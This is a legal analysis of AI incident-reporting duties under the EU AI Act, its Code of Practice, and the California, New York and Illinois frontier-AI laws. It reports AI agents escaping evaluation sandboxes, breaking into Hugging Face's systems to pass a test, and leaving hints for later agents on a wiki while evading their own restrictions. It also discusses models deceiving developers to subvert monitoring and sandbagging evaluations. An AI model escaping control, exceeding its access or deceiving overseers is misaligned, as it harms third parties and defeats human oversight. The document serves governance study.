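For a chatbot that helps with a weapon, the remaining reporting duty is Article 55(1)(c). It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted by act legal. Providers must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". As adopted, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate a model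 below that level as having systemic risk. Unless it does so, neither Article 55 nor Article 73 would normally require a report about a small model that someone has adapted to give advice on explosives.

Article 55 applies to models, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only in relation to AI systems. The Commission acknowledges this mismatch in its draft guidance and refers providers to its guidelines on general-purpose models and to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can sign to help show that they comply. Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter deals with serious incidents.

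The Code mainly adds fixed deadlines and a category missing from Article 3(49), cybersecurity breaches. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. For incidents involving deaths or critical infrastructure, the Code uses the same deadlines as Article 73.

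| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (signatories) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Only if it leads to a listed harm | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
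| Near miss | No report | No incident report, but it can lead to a new risk assessment |

The category of cybersecurity breaches is important for weapons because it includes the theft of a model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights could remove the model's safeguards and use it to plan attacks, even though the theft would not immediately kill anyone or cause infrastructure to fail.

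The Code also refers to near misses, a term that does not appear in the Act. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a compliance-training firm, finds the term in three places. Signatories draw on near misses when they identify risks. A near miss can also oblige them to reassess their safety framework or to update a Model Report, the document they send the AI Office describing a model's risks. So if a chatbot advised a poisoner whom police caught in time, the AI Office could still learn of it through an updated risk assessment, months later and perhaps without details of the case. The Code sets no deadline for reporting the near miss itself.

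The Act binds providers, but the Commission's guidance and guidelines do not. The Code does not bind companies that haven't signed it, and even a signatory that missed the five-day deadline would not automatically have broken the law. The Commission would have to show a breach of Article 55. It could cite the missed deadline as evidence of "undue delay", but the company could reply that a cybersecurity breach without a listed harm was never a serious incident under the Act. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other adequate way.

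The maximum fine is the same for both duties. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts it at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to meet the Article 73 duties. TNW gives the same figures for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026, including for supplying incomplete information.

### The attack on Hugging Face

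OpenAI's agents gave Article 55 its first serious test in July 2026, during an internal evaluation of how well the company's models could exploit software vulnerabilities. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access.

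The attack began during an evaluation on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. An agent found a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored copies of software packages, and used it to reach the internet. The agents then broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

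The case prompted Anthropic, another developer, to review more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs. It found three in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or access points that required no login.

A Commission official said on 31 July, in remarks carried by Reuters, that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. OpenAI must therefore have informed the Commission by 21 July. Whether that met the Code's five-day deadline depends on when the company learned that its own models were involved.

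Whether OpenAI had to report at all is also disputed. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes the filing as a report to the AI Office and links to an earlier article that called it a notification under the AI Act. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which made the legal dispute widely known, reportedly described the companies' disclosures as voluntary. A company can file a report as a precaution without accepting that the law required it.

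#### Whether the attack caused a listed harm

Nobody is known to have died or been injured. A platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure, and the attack did not destroy it. If the intruders reached personal data, the breach could infringe privacy rights, but on the Commission's draft reading only a large-scale infringement would count as a serious incident. Hardwareluxx reports that the attack did not affect other models, datasets or software packages on the customer side of the platform.

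Serious harm to property is perhaps the most plausible category, because Hugging Face must have spent money repairing its systems. However, the draft's test is whether property has lost its intended use, and a platform that keeps running has not. This absence of a listed harm is why Fischer and Presta doubt that the attack had to be reported. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a Lawfare article, Herbosch (2026) instead considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

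OpenAI's duty is easier to establish under the Code, which it has signed. An attack in which a company's models escape their test environment and break into another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Code is voluntary and cannot by itself widen the Act's definition.

#### Whether the Act applies to testing

The second objection would put the incident outside the Act regardless of the harm. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. According to TNW, OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released.

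Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He doubts that an agent's escape during development counts as putting it into service, and he thinks the law's drafters never foresaw such escapes.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, accepted part of this. The official said the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected some of its EU customers. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

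The comparison is a sensible argument for regulating escapes, but it has less support in the Act's text. The test in Article 2(8) is whether a model has been placed on the market or put into service, which are normally company decisions, and it does not consider effects on the market. Article 2(8) also makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, to which the Act does apply. The agents acted in real-world conditions once they were on the internet. But the Act defines such testing as the temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had not set up such a trial.

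The Commission could also point out that Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI had duties under Article 55, and it would be harder to treat everything that model did as pre-market testing. OpenAI could answer that the version evaluated had its filters switched off and so was not the product it had sold, and that the unreleased model caused most of the damage.

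The other argument, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is that the Act can apply as soon as a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. On this reading, Article 2(8) excludes the work done before internal deployment, which would probably still include an evaluation like OpenAI's. The argument would be stronger if an unreleased model attacked another company after its developer's engineers had been using it every day to write software.

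The outcome matters particularly for weapons because developers test whether a model can help with biological or cyber weapons mainly before release, often with safeguards removed. Arnold and Llerena expect the most capable models to be internal ones, with fewer restrictions than public versions. If Scannell is right, the Act does not require developers to report what happens before release, even an escape that harms someone outside the company. If the Commission is right, an escape that affects the EU market can be reportable, but the Act still does not cover a dangerous result that stays inside the company.

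#### Incidents that others discovered

Other cases suggest that the Commission may not learn of an incident even when it believes a duty to report exists. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some agents tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site.

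Press reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported this case. TNW and ABC Color say that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had submitted a report about the wiki. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. In ABC Color's quotation, Regnier discusses the wiki and then confirms "an incident report" from OpenAI without naming its subject, so the outlets may have understood him differently. He declined to say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company acted "without undue delay".

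Hennis doubts that the wiki case was a serious incident in any case, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account points to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Outside researchers found the noticeboard, but he adds that the Code suggests monitoring public forums for unusual patterns of use, a method that could also have found it.

Outside researchers also revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be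 interpreting the reporting duty relatively narrowly.

### Requests for information and findings of breach

The AI Office has asked questions but has so far not publicly found that either company broke the law. It could not formally enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, although the duty to report had already applied for a year. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

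For general-purpose models, the Commission makes these requests under Article 91. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. A request can lead to enforcement, but the Commission may send one without suspecting a particular breach.

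In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed in Dublin that the AI Office had sent such requests. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received them because the AI Office considered their disclosures insufficient. Some outlets, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, called this an investigation, as did Fischer and Presta. But no source establishes that the Commission has opened an investigation in the narrower legal sense of formal proceedings. Hardwareluxx noted at the time that the Commission had not established a breach or imposed a sanction.

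Virkkunen's later comments suggest that the earlier requests were mainly about general safety practices. On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. It asked how many had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

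Three days later, she told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Providers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, even when they have a duty to report.

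Virkkunen said companies must always report an incident, but the Act requires them to report only serious ones. She may have been speaking loosely or describing the Commission's broader reading of the Act. The difference will matter if the Commission ever tries to fine a company for not reporting an incident. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the matter as questions from the Commission.

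The AI Office's questions concern cyberattacks, which Virkkunen currently considers the main risk. According to the Swiss news agency AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she has also warned that powerful models could help develop biological weapons or fall into the hands of terrorists. Such incidents would be harder for outsiders to discover than the intrusion Hugging Face could see on its servers, because only the provider and the user may ever see a conversation about growing a pathogen.

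### Who may read a report

A report that reaches an authority is subject to Article 78 of the Act, which requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. Article 55(3) expressly extends this to information about general-purpose models. As adopted in 2024, Article 78 protects five interests in particular:

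- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security interests
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- information classified under EU or national law

National security and classified information are separate grounds for confidentiality under Article 78, so an authority could withhold an account of how a chatbot helped someone enrich a toxin even if no government had classified it. Article 78 restricts what authorities do with a report after they receive it, while classification and export rules can limit what a company writes in it.

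Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and they must protect it against cyberattack and delete it when they no longer need it. They may still exchange information with one another and issue warnings. If the AI Office learned that a model had a dangerous flaw, Article 78 would not stop it from alerting national authorities or the public, although it might have to leave out the details.

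Under Article 78(3), an authority that wants to disclose certain information exchanged in confidence between national authorities, or between them and the Commission, must first consult the authority that supplied it and the deployer. The rule applies when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement, migration or border control, and when disclosure would jeopardise public and national security interests.

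The Commission would have to consult the national regulator and the police before releasing sensitive parts of the report on the border police's drone that mistook a drowning swimmer for debris. The text does not expressly give either of them a veto. But the exchange excludes sensitive operational data about police and border work, so the Commission might never receive the part that explains what the drone was doing there.

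Article 78(5) also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information, including incident reports, with regulators outside the EU under suitable confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for the United States to learn about incidents that American law does not require companies to report. An American regulator could then know more about an American company's incident than the European public does.

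The AI Act gives the public no right to read incident reports. However, Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents, gives EU citizens and anyone living or registered in a member state the right to request documents that the Commission holds. This includes the AI Office's files, because the office is part of the Commission.

The right has broad exceptions. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence and military matters or international relations, and no competing public interest can override that refusal. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires release. It normally consults the company that wrote the document, unless it is already clear whether the document should be released. If only some passages are sensitive,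 it must release the rest.

Suppose a journalist in Lyon asked the Commission for OpenAI's report on Hugging Face. The Commission could withhold the vulnerability's technical description on security grounds, and much of the rest because its inquiries were continuing. The EU courts have allowed it to presume, without examining each document, that competition and state-aid files are confidential. It is unclear whether this presumption also covers incident reports. The journalist would normally get an answer within 15 working days and, if refused, could ask the Commission to reconsider, then go to the EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman.

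Reports under Article 73 go first to national authorities, which are subject to differing national freedom-of-information laws. When a national authority passes a report to the Commission, the member state may ask the Commission not to release it without the state's agreement. The Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state must justify any objection under the exceptions in the EU's access-to-documents regulation.

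A narrower request, for only the number of reports the AI Office has received and the dates they arrived, might have a better chance, because those details reveal little about a vulnerability or a trade secret. At a press briefing, Regnier declined to give the date of OpenAI's report, but if someone formally requested a document containing that date, the Commission would have to identify the exception that justified withholding it.

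## What California, New York and Illinois leave out of the reportable event

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same words to define the incidents that a frontier developer must report. All three exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of *catastrophic risk*, and much of the duty to report depends on that term. A developer may still have to report when a federal agency loses control of a commercial model and someone gets hurt. When a model helps with weapons, the bigger obstacle to reporting is usually that the laws, with one exception, require a report only after death, injury or damage.

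### How SB 53 defines catastrophic risk

California's definition is in section 22757.11 of its Business and Professions Code, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of the harm must come from a single incident. If a chatbot taught 60 unconnected people how to poison someone and each killed one person, no single incident would reach the threshold.

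The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

Conventional explosives are not on the list. If a model helped someone build a truck bomb, the incident would probably not meet the definition, even if the bomb killed 80 people.

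For cyberattacks, the text doesn't specify whose oversight counts. If a criminal gang watches its AI agent and corrects it every few hours, that supervision may keep the attack from being reportable. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* recounts a Russian espionage operation, described by Anthropic, in which AI agents automatically rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it. The spies delegated that task but may well have supervised the rest of the operation.

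One of SB 53's three exclusions covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. If a chatbot only repeated a recipe from a published textbook, its answer would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law, however many people died. That gives the developer a better defence than it has in the EU, where the test in the Commission's draft guidance is whether the same harm would have occurred without the system. The defence is weaker if the model combined scattered facts into one protocol or helped the user work out why a batch had failed. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose agent carries out an attack itself.

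Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. This mostly repeats a condition in the definition. It could still matter for weapons, because a military system may combine a language model with sensors, maps and control software, and the model's developer can argue that another component was at fault.

The last exclusion is the one for lawful federal activity. SB 53 defines neither "lawful activity" nor "federal government".

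### Which incidents depend on the definition

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them use the phrase "catastrophic risk" and therefore inherit all three exclusions.

| Critical safety incident | Harm required | Do the exclusions apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
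| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Yes, probably on the scale in the definition | Yes |
| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable if they lead to even one injury, which need not be serious, but not if they cause only financial damage. If a runaway agent destroyed $500 million worth of data without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control. The damage would also be too small to qualify as a catastrophic risk.

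It is less clear how much harm it takes for a catastrophic risk to "materialize". Suppose a model gives expert help with a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but the attacker botches the release and three people die. On a strict reading, the risk is one of more than 50 casualties, so it has not materialized. On a looser reading, it has, because a catastrophic danger became real and killed three people. The strict reading fits the definition better, because the definition specifies the amount of harm, but a state official who wanted to hear about the case could defend the looser one.

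### When a federal agency's use ends in deaths

Suppose the US Air Force runs a commercial frontier model, and 60 civilians die in an Air Force operation. Whether the developer has to report the deaths depends on what the model did. In several versions of this case, the federal exclusion makes no difference.

In the simplest version, the model ranks possible targets and an officer approves each strike. The model mistakes a market for a barracks, and the officer doesn't notice. This would probably not be reportable even without the exclusion, because the model did not help with any of the listed weapons, it did not evade anyone's control, and a human made the decision.

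If the model instead selects and attacks the market with nobody supervising it, the test is whether the act would have been murder if a human had done it. A soldier who kills in a lawful attack does not commit murder, and a soldier who makes an honest mistake about a target usually lacks the intent that murder requires. So the definition already leaves out most of the lawful strikes that the exclusion would cover.

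The exclusion matters much more for cyber operations. SB 53's list includes cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, whether or not they are crimes. If the Air Force's AI agents shut down an enemy's power grid on their own and 60 hospital patients die, the harm could meet every part of the definition. The developer's duty to report it as a materialized catastrophic risk would then depend on whether the operation was lawful federal activity.

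Suppose the agents spread from the enemy's grid to hospitals in a neutral country, patients die, and the Air Force cannot stop the agents. That looks like a loss of control causing death, which the developer must report even if the original operation was lawful. The deaths might also count as a materialized catastrophic risk, since the agents evaded their user's control. The government could reply that the risk still came "from" a lawful activity, because accidents are among the risks of any operation. The developer could answer that the escape was not a government activity. Because a loss of control that injures someone is reportable anyway, this dispute would matter only if nobody was hurt, for example if the agents caused $2 billion in damage but no injuries.

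The exclusion also does not cover foreign theft. If a hostile intelligence service copied the weights from an Air Force server and used them in an attack that injured someone, the developer would have to report the incident.

In each of these cases, the developer's 15 days begin only when it learns what happened, and the Air Force may not tell it. A confidentiality term in the developer's federal contract could also override the duty to report.

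### Who decides what is lawful

SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a federal activity was lawful. In practice the developer decides first, when it works out whether it has anything to report. If it concludes that the activity was lawful and no other category applies, it files nothing, and Cal OES has no report to question. The attorney general could seek a penalty later, but a court would then have to decide whether a federal operation was lawful when the government might refuse to disclose its details.

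The text also does not specify which body of law counts. An operation could comply with American statutes and still breach international law. Lawyers may argue for years about whether a single strike was legal, but the developer has 15 days to report. SB 53 has a good-faith defence for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its reporting section has no equivalent for a developer that wrongly decides not to report.

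The exclusion also gives developers a reason not to report harm from federal operations. Reporting such harm as a materialized catastrophic risk implies that their customer may have broken the law. Few suppliers will want to imply that on incomplete information, particularly if they hope to renew the contract.

### Whether a contractor's work is federal activity

The EU's military exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity that carries out the activity. The state laws have no such wording, so a private company would have to show that its work is an activity "of" the federal government.

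The company's argument is strongest when the company does the government's work under the government's direction. Private contractors run the main US nuclear weapons laboratories, where expert help with nuclear weapons is exactly what staff might want from a model. An exclusion limited to soldiers and civil servants would miss one of its most obvious uses. The argument is much weaker for a defence company that develops a product at its own expense and hopes to sell it to the Pentagon later. A firm that runs cyber operations from its own offices under an agency's contract falls in between.

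Some evidence also suggests that contractors are not included at all. The legislature did not name them, even though it considered contractors elsewhere in the bill, where a 2025 amendment removed them from the whistleblower protections. That amendment, however, concerned people who work for AI developers.

The exclusion covers only the federal government and possibly its contractors, so state police forces and the militaries of American allies cannot rely on it. If the British armed forces used an American model in an unsupervised cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage, the developer might have to report it to California. The developer would not have to report the same attack on that ground if the US military carried it out lawfully.

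### How the exclusion entered the bill

Legislators added the exclusion to SB 53 late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists it among the changes made since the committee first approved the bill 10–0. In the same period, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and limited certain critical safety incidents to those that "actually result in harm".

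The analysis gives one reason for all the changes, "to address opposition concerns", and lists no separate reason for the federal exclusion. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. The summary doesn't connect any of the opposing groups with the federal exclusion.

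Other changes narrowed the bill, but lowering the death threshold broadened it. In July, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the threshold as more than 100 deaths, and by September it was more than 50.

The legislature may have excluded federal work because states have little power to regulate the federal government's own operations. Another possible reason is that, without the exclusion, a company supplying a nuclear weapons laboratory might have had to treat the laboratory's ordinary work as a catastrophic risk and describe in a public document how it managed that risk. Neither reason requires keeping the incidents from state officials. The legislature could have excluded federal work from the public documents and still required a confidential report when people died.

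### The New York and Illinois versions

New York and Illinois both keep the federal-activity exclusion word for word. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. An amending bill published by the New York State Senate then repealed and replaced the original article. The current definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), follow California's almost exactly.

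| Clause | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of a catastrophic risk and the three kinds of model behaviour | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage; three behaviours | Same | Same |
| Exclusion for lawful federal activity | Yes | Same words | Same words |
| Exclusions for public information and for other software | Yes | Same | Same |
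| Four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes | Same | Same |
| Meaning of "person" in "frontier developer" | Not in the definitions section | Nongovernmental | Nongovernmental |
| Reports about models below the computing threshold | Encouraged | Not mentioned in the reporting section | Encouraged |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state agency accepts |

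Because of how New York and Illinois define "person", a federal agency that trained its own frontier model could not be a frontier developer in either state, and would have no duty to report even if it lost control of the model and people died. The result would probably be the same in California, because states have limited power over federal operations.

California's SB 53 has a clause on conflicts with federal contracts. The Illinois act's section on duties and obligations has no such clause, and it makes the act's duties cumulative with those in other laws. A developer with a confidentiality term in a Pentagon contract may therefore have a weaker excuse for not reporting an injury to Illinois than to California. A federal statute or a valid classification order could still override state law.

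From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors. The audit covers the developer's safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It does not directly cover the separate reporting section. An auditor who examined the framework's incident procedures might still discover that a company had been classifying incidents too narrowly, which neither Cal OES nor New York's office could learn from a lack of reports.

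The three states also have different ways to correct a poor definition. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but its remit doesn't include "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". New York's office must include any recommended changes to the law in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do the same from 2029. Either body could propose a wider incident definition or a narrower federal exclusion.

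Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national compliance standard. This reduces duplicated work for developers, but it also means the laws have the same gaps, so an incident that isn't reportable in California is very unlikely to be reportable in New York or Illinois.

### A dangerous capability is not an incident

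Suppose a company's testers discover that its new model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Nobody has made the agent, so no catastrophic risk has materialized. The company still controls the model and its weights, and the model answered the testers' questions without deceiving anyone. The discovery is therefore not a critical safety incident in any of the three states.

The state may still learn about the capability through a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary every three months by default, covering risks from internal use of its models. The developer can submit it through the same portal that accepts incident reports, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to. New York will require similar summaries under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), as will Illinois.

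These summaries may leave out the nerve-agent result because they must cover risk "resulting from internal use", and the main danger from a model that teaches chemistry to beginners comes from outside users. They are better suited to dangers such as an agent that evades monitoring while the company's engineers use it to write software. A developer might still include the test result, for example if an employee could misuse the model. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send summaries. The duty also depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, so a company that used a model in-house for the Pentagon could leave out risks from lawful federal activity.

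If the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. New York has the same rule (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). The company may redact details to protect national security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The public could therefore learn that the model did worryingly well on a chemical weapons test without learning how it did so.

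The duty to publish begins when the company releases the model to third parties, so if it decides that the model is too dangerous to release, it doesn't have to publish anything about it. The internal-use summaries are then the main formal way for the state to learn about the capability, but only if the company keeps using the model and treats the capability as a risk of that use. An employee responsible for managing these risks could also report to the attorney general or a federal authority, with protection against retaliation, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.

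General federal law does not fill the gap. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, but a successful weapons test is not a cybersecurity incident. CNA notes that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour in testing if the behaviour causes no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm and triggers no sector-specific rule.

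#### The exception for deception

Deception is the only critical safety incident that does not require harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that a clause like this can determine whether an event is reportable before anyone has been hurt. The clause applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining a nerve agent doesn't trigger the duty to report, because the user is the one being deceptive, and neither does a chatbot that lies to a user rather than to its developer.

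The deception must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If researchers test whether a model will lie to them and it does, they have nothing to report. But suppose they test its knowledge of pathogens and it deliberately gives wrong answers to appear harmless. That evaluation was designed to measure knowledge, not elicit deception, so the exemption arguably doesn't apply. If the researchers could show that the model had hidden a serious weapons capability, the company would have a fairly strong reason to report it. It would be hard, though, to prove that the model was deceiving them and not just getting the answers wrong.

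### The breakouts of 2026

Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met the state definitions. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at California's Office of Emergency Services, was firmer about the attack on Hugging Face. He told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, is more cautious, calling it "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable under the three state definitions. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of autonomous AI misbehaviour, finds that nearly every incident it examined appears to fall outside California's definition, but leaves judgments about particular incidents to a separate legal analysis.

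The main reason is that nobody is known to have been hurt. Without an injury, a loss of control isn't reportable, and the damage from the Hugging Face attack seems to have been far below $1 billion. The incident might still have been reportable as deception. The exemption for evaluations might not have protected OpenAI, because the agents were taking a hacking test that was not designed to make them deceive the company. But someone would have to show that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, and that this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Breaking through a technical barrier is not necessarily deception. Snow's conclusion is therefore reasonable, though a statement at a hearing would not bind a court.

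State officials can investigate an incident that nobody had to report. In autumn 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving the company and its models, ITWeb reported. But officials have to know about an incident before they can investigate it. The companies and outside investigators made the Hugging Face attack public. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, there might be no outside victim to notice until someone released the pathogen.

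### Whether the laws should cover near misses

Near misses include weapons plots that police stop in time and escaped agents that engineers contain. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argues for covering them in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, similarly points to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes so that airlines elsewhere can avoid the same mistake. He also observes that governments and businesses that use AI encounter near misses, and that these may not trigger existing reporting duties.

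The argument is particularly strong for weapons. Ordinary products usually have many small failures before a large one, so even a law that waits for injuries will produce some early warnings. With a pathogen or a nerve agent, the first harmful case could kill hundreds of people. If several developers had each caught a user making progress towards the same weapon, state officials would learn more from comparing those cases than any one company could from its own.

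Near-miss reports would also show how often safeguards work. *Deviant Machines* argues that an adequate reporting system needs to count contained cases as well as failures. Ten escapes in a year would suggest much stronger safeguards if companies had contained 10,000 attempts than if they had contained five. Companies don't always have these numbers themselves. The same study notes that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents.

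The main objection to wider triggers is that they would produce too many reports. People ask chatbots about poisons and explosives all the time, mostly for harmless reasons, and developers could describe each refusal as a near miss. They would have good reason to over-report, because a missing report can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, while an unnecessary one has almost no downside. Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report developers submit, and a small staff working through thousands of blocked conversations might overlook a serious one.

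A broad reporting duty could also discourage testing. If every alarming result had to go to the state, a company's lawyers might want its researchers to run fewer experiments. A government file describing how people had nearly succeeded in building weapons would also be an attractive target for theft.

Several proposals try to limit these problems without waiting for harm. A supporter of a federal incident database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, suggests requiring companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Including threats could cover a foiled weapons plot, which none of the three state laws does. Under the same proposal, companies could report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. *AI Incident Monitoring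 through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests encouraging voluntary near-miss reports by offering protection from liability or regulatory credit for good faith, which would partly address the worry about testing.

The over-reporting objection is convincing against a duty to report every near miss, but much less convincing against a duty to report a short list of serious ones. A legislature could require a report when a model gives a user expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon despite the developer's safeguards, or when an agent breaks into another organisation's systems. Neither rule would require an injury, and neither would cover the millions of ordinary refusals. The states' present rules are far from causing over-reporting, since a year of widely publicised breakouts produced no case that clearly qualified.

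## Public-records exemptions for reports filed with the states

When an incident meets California's definition, the developer reports it to Cal OES. SB 53 exempts these reports, whatever they contain, from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law, so the public has no right to see them. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. All three states must produce annual summaries, but these may reveal little more than the number of incidents.

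### How a report moves through Cal OES

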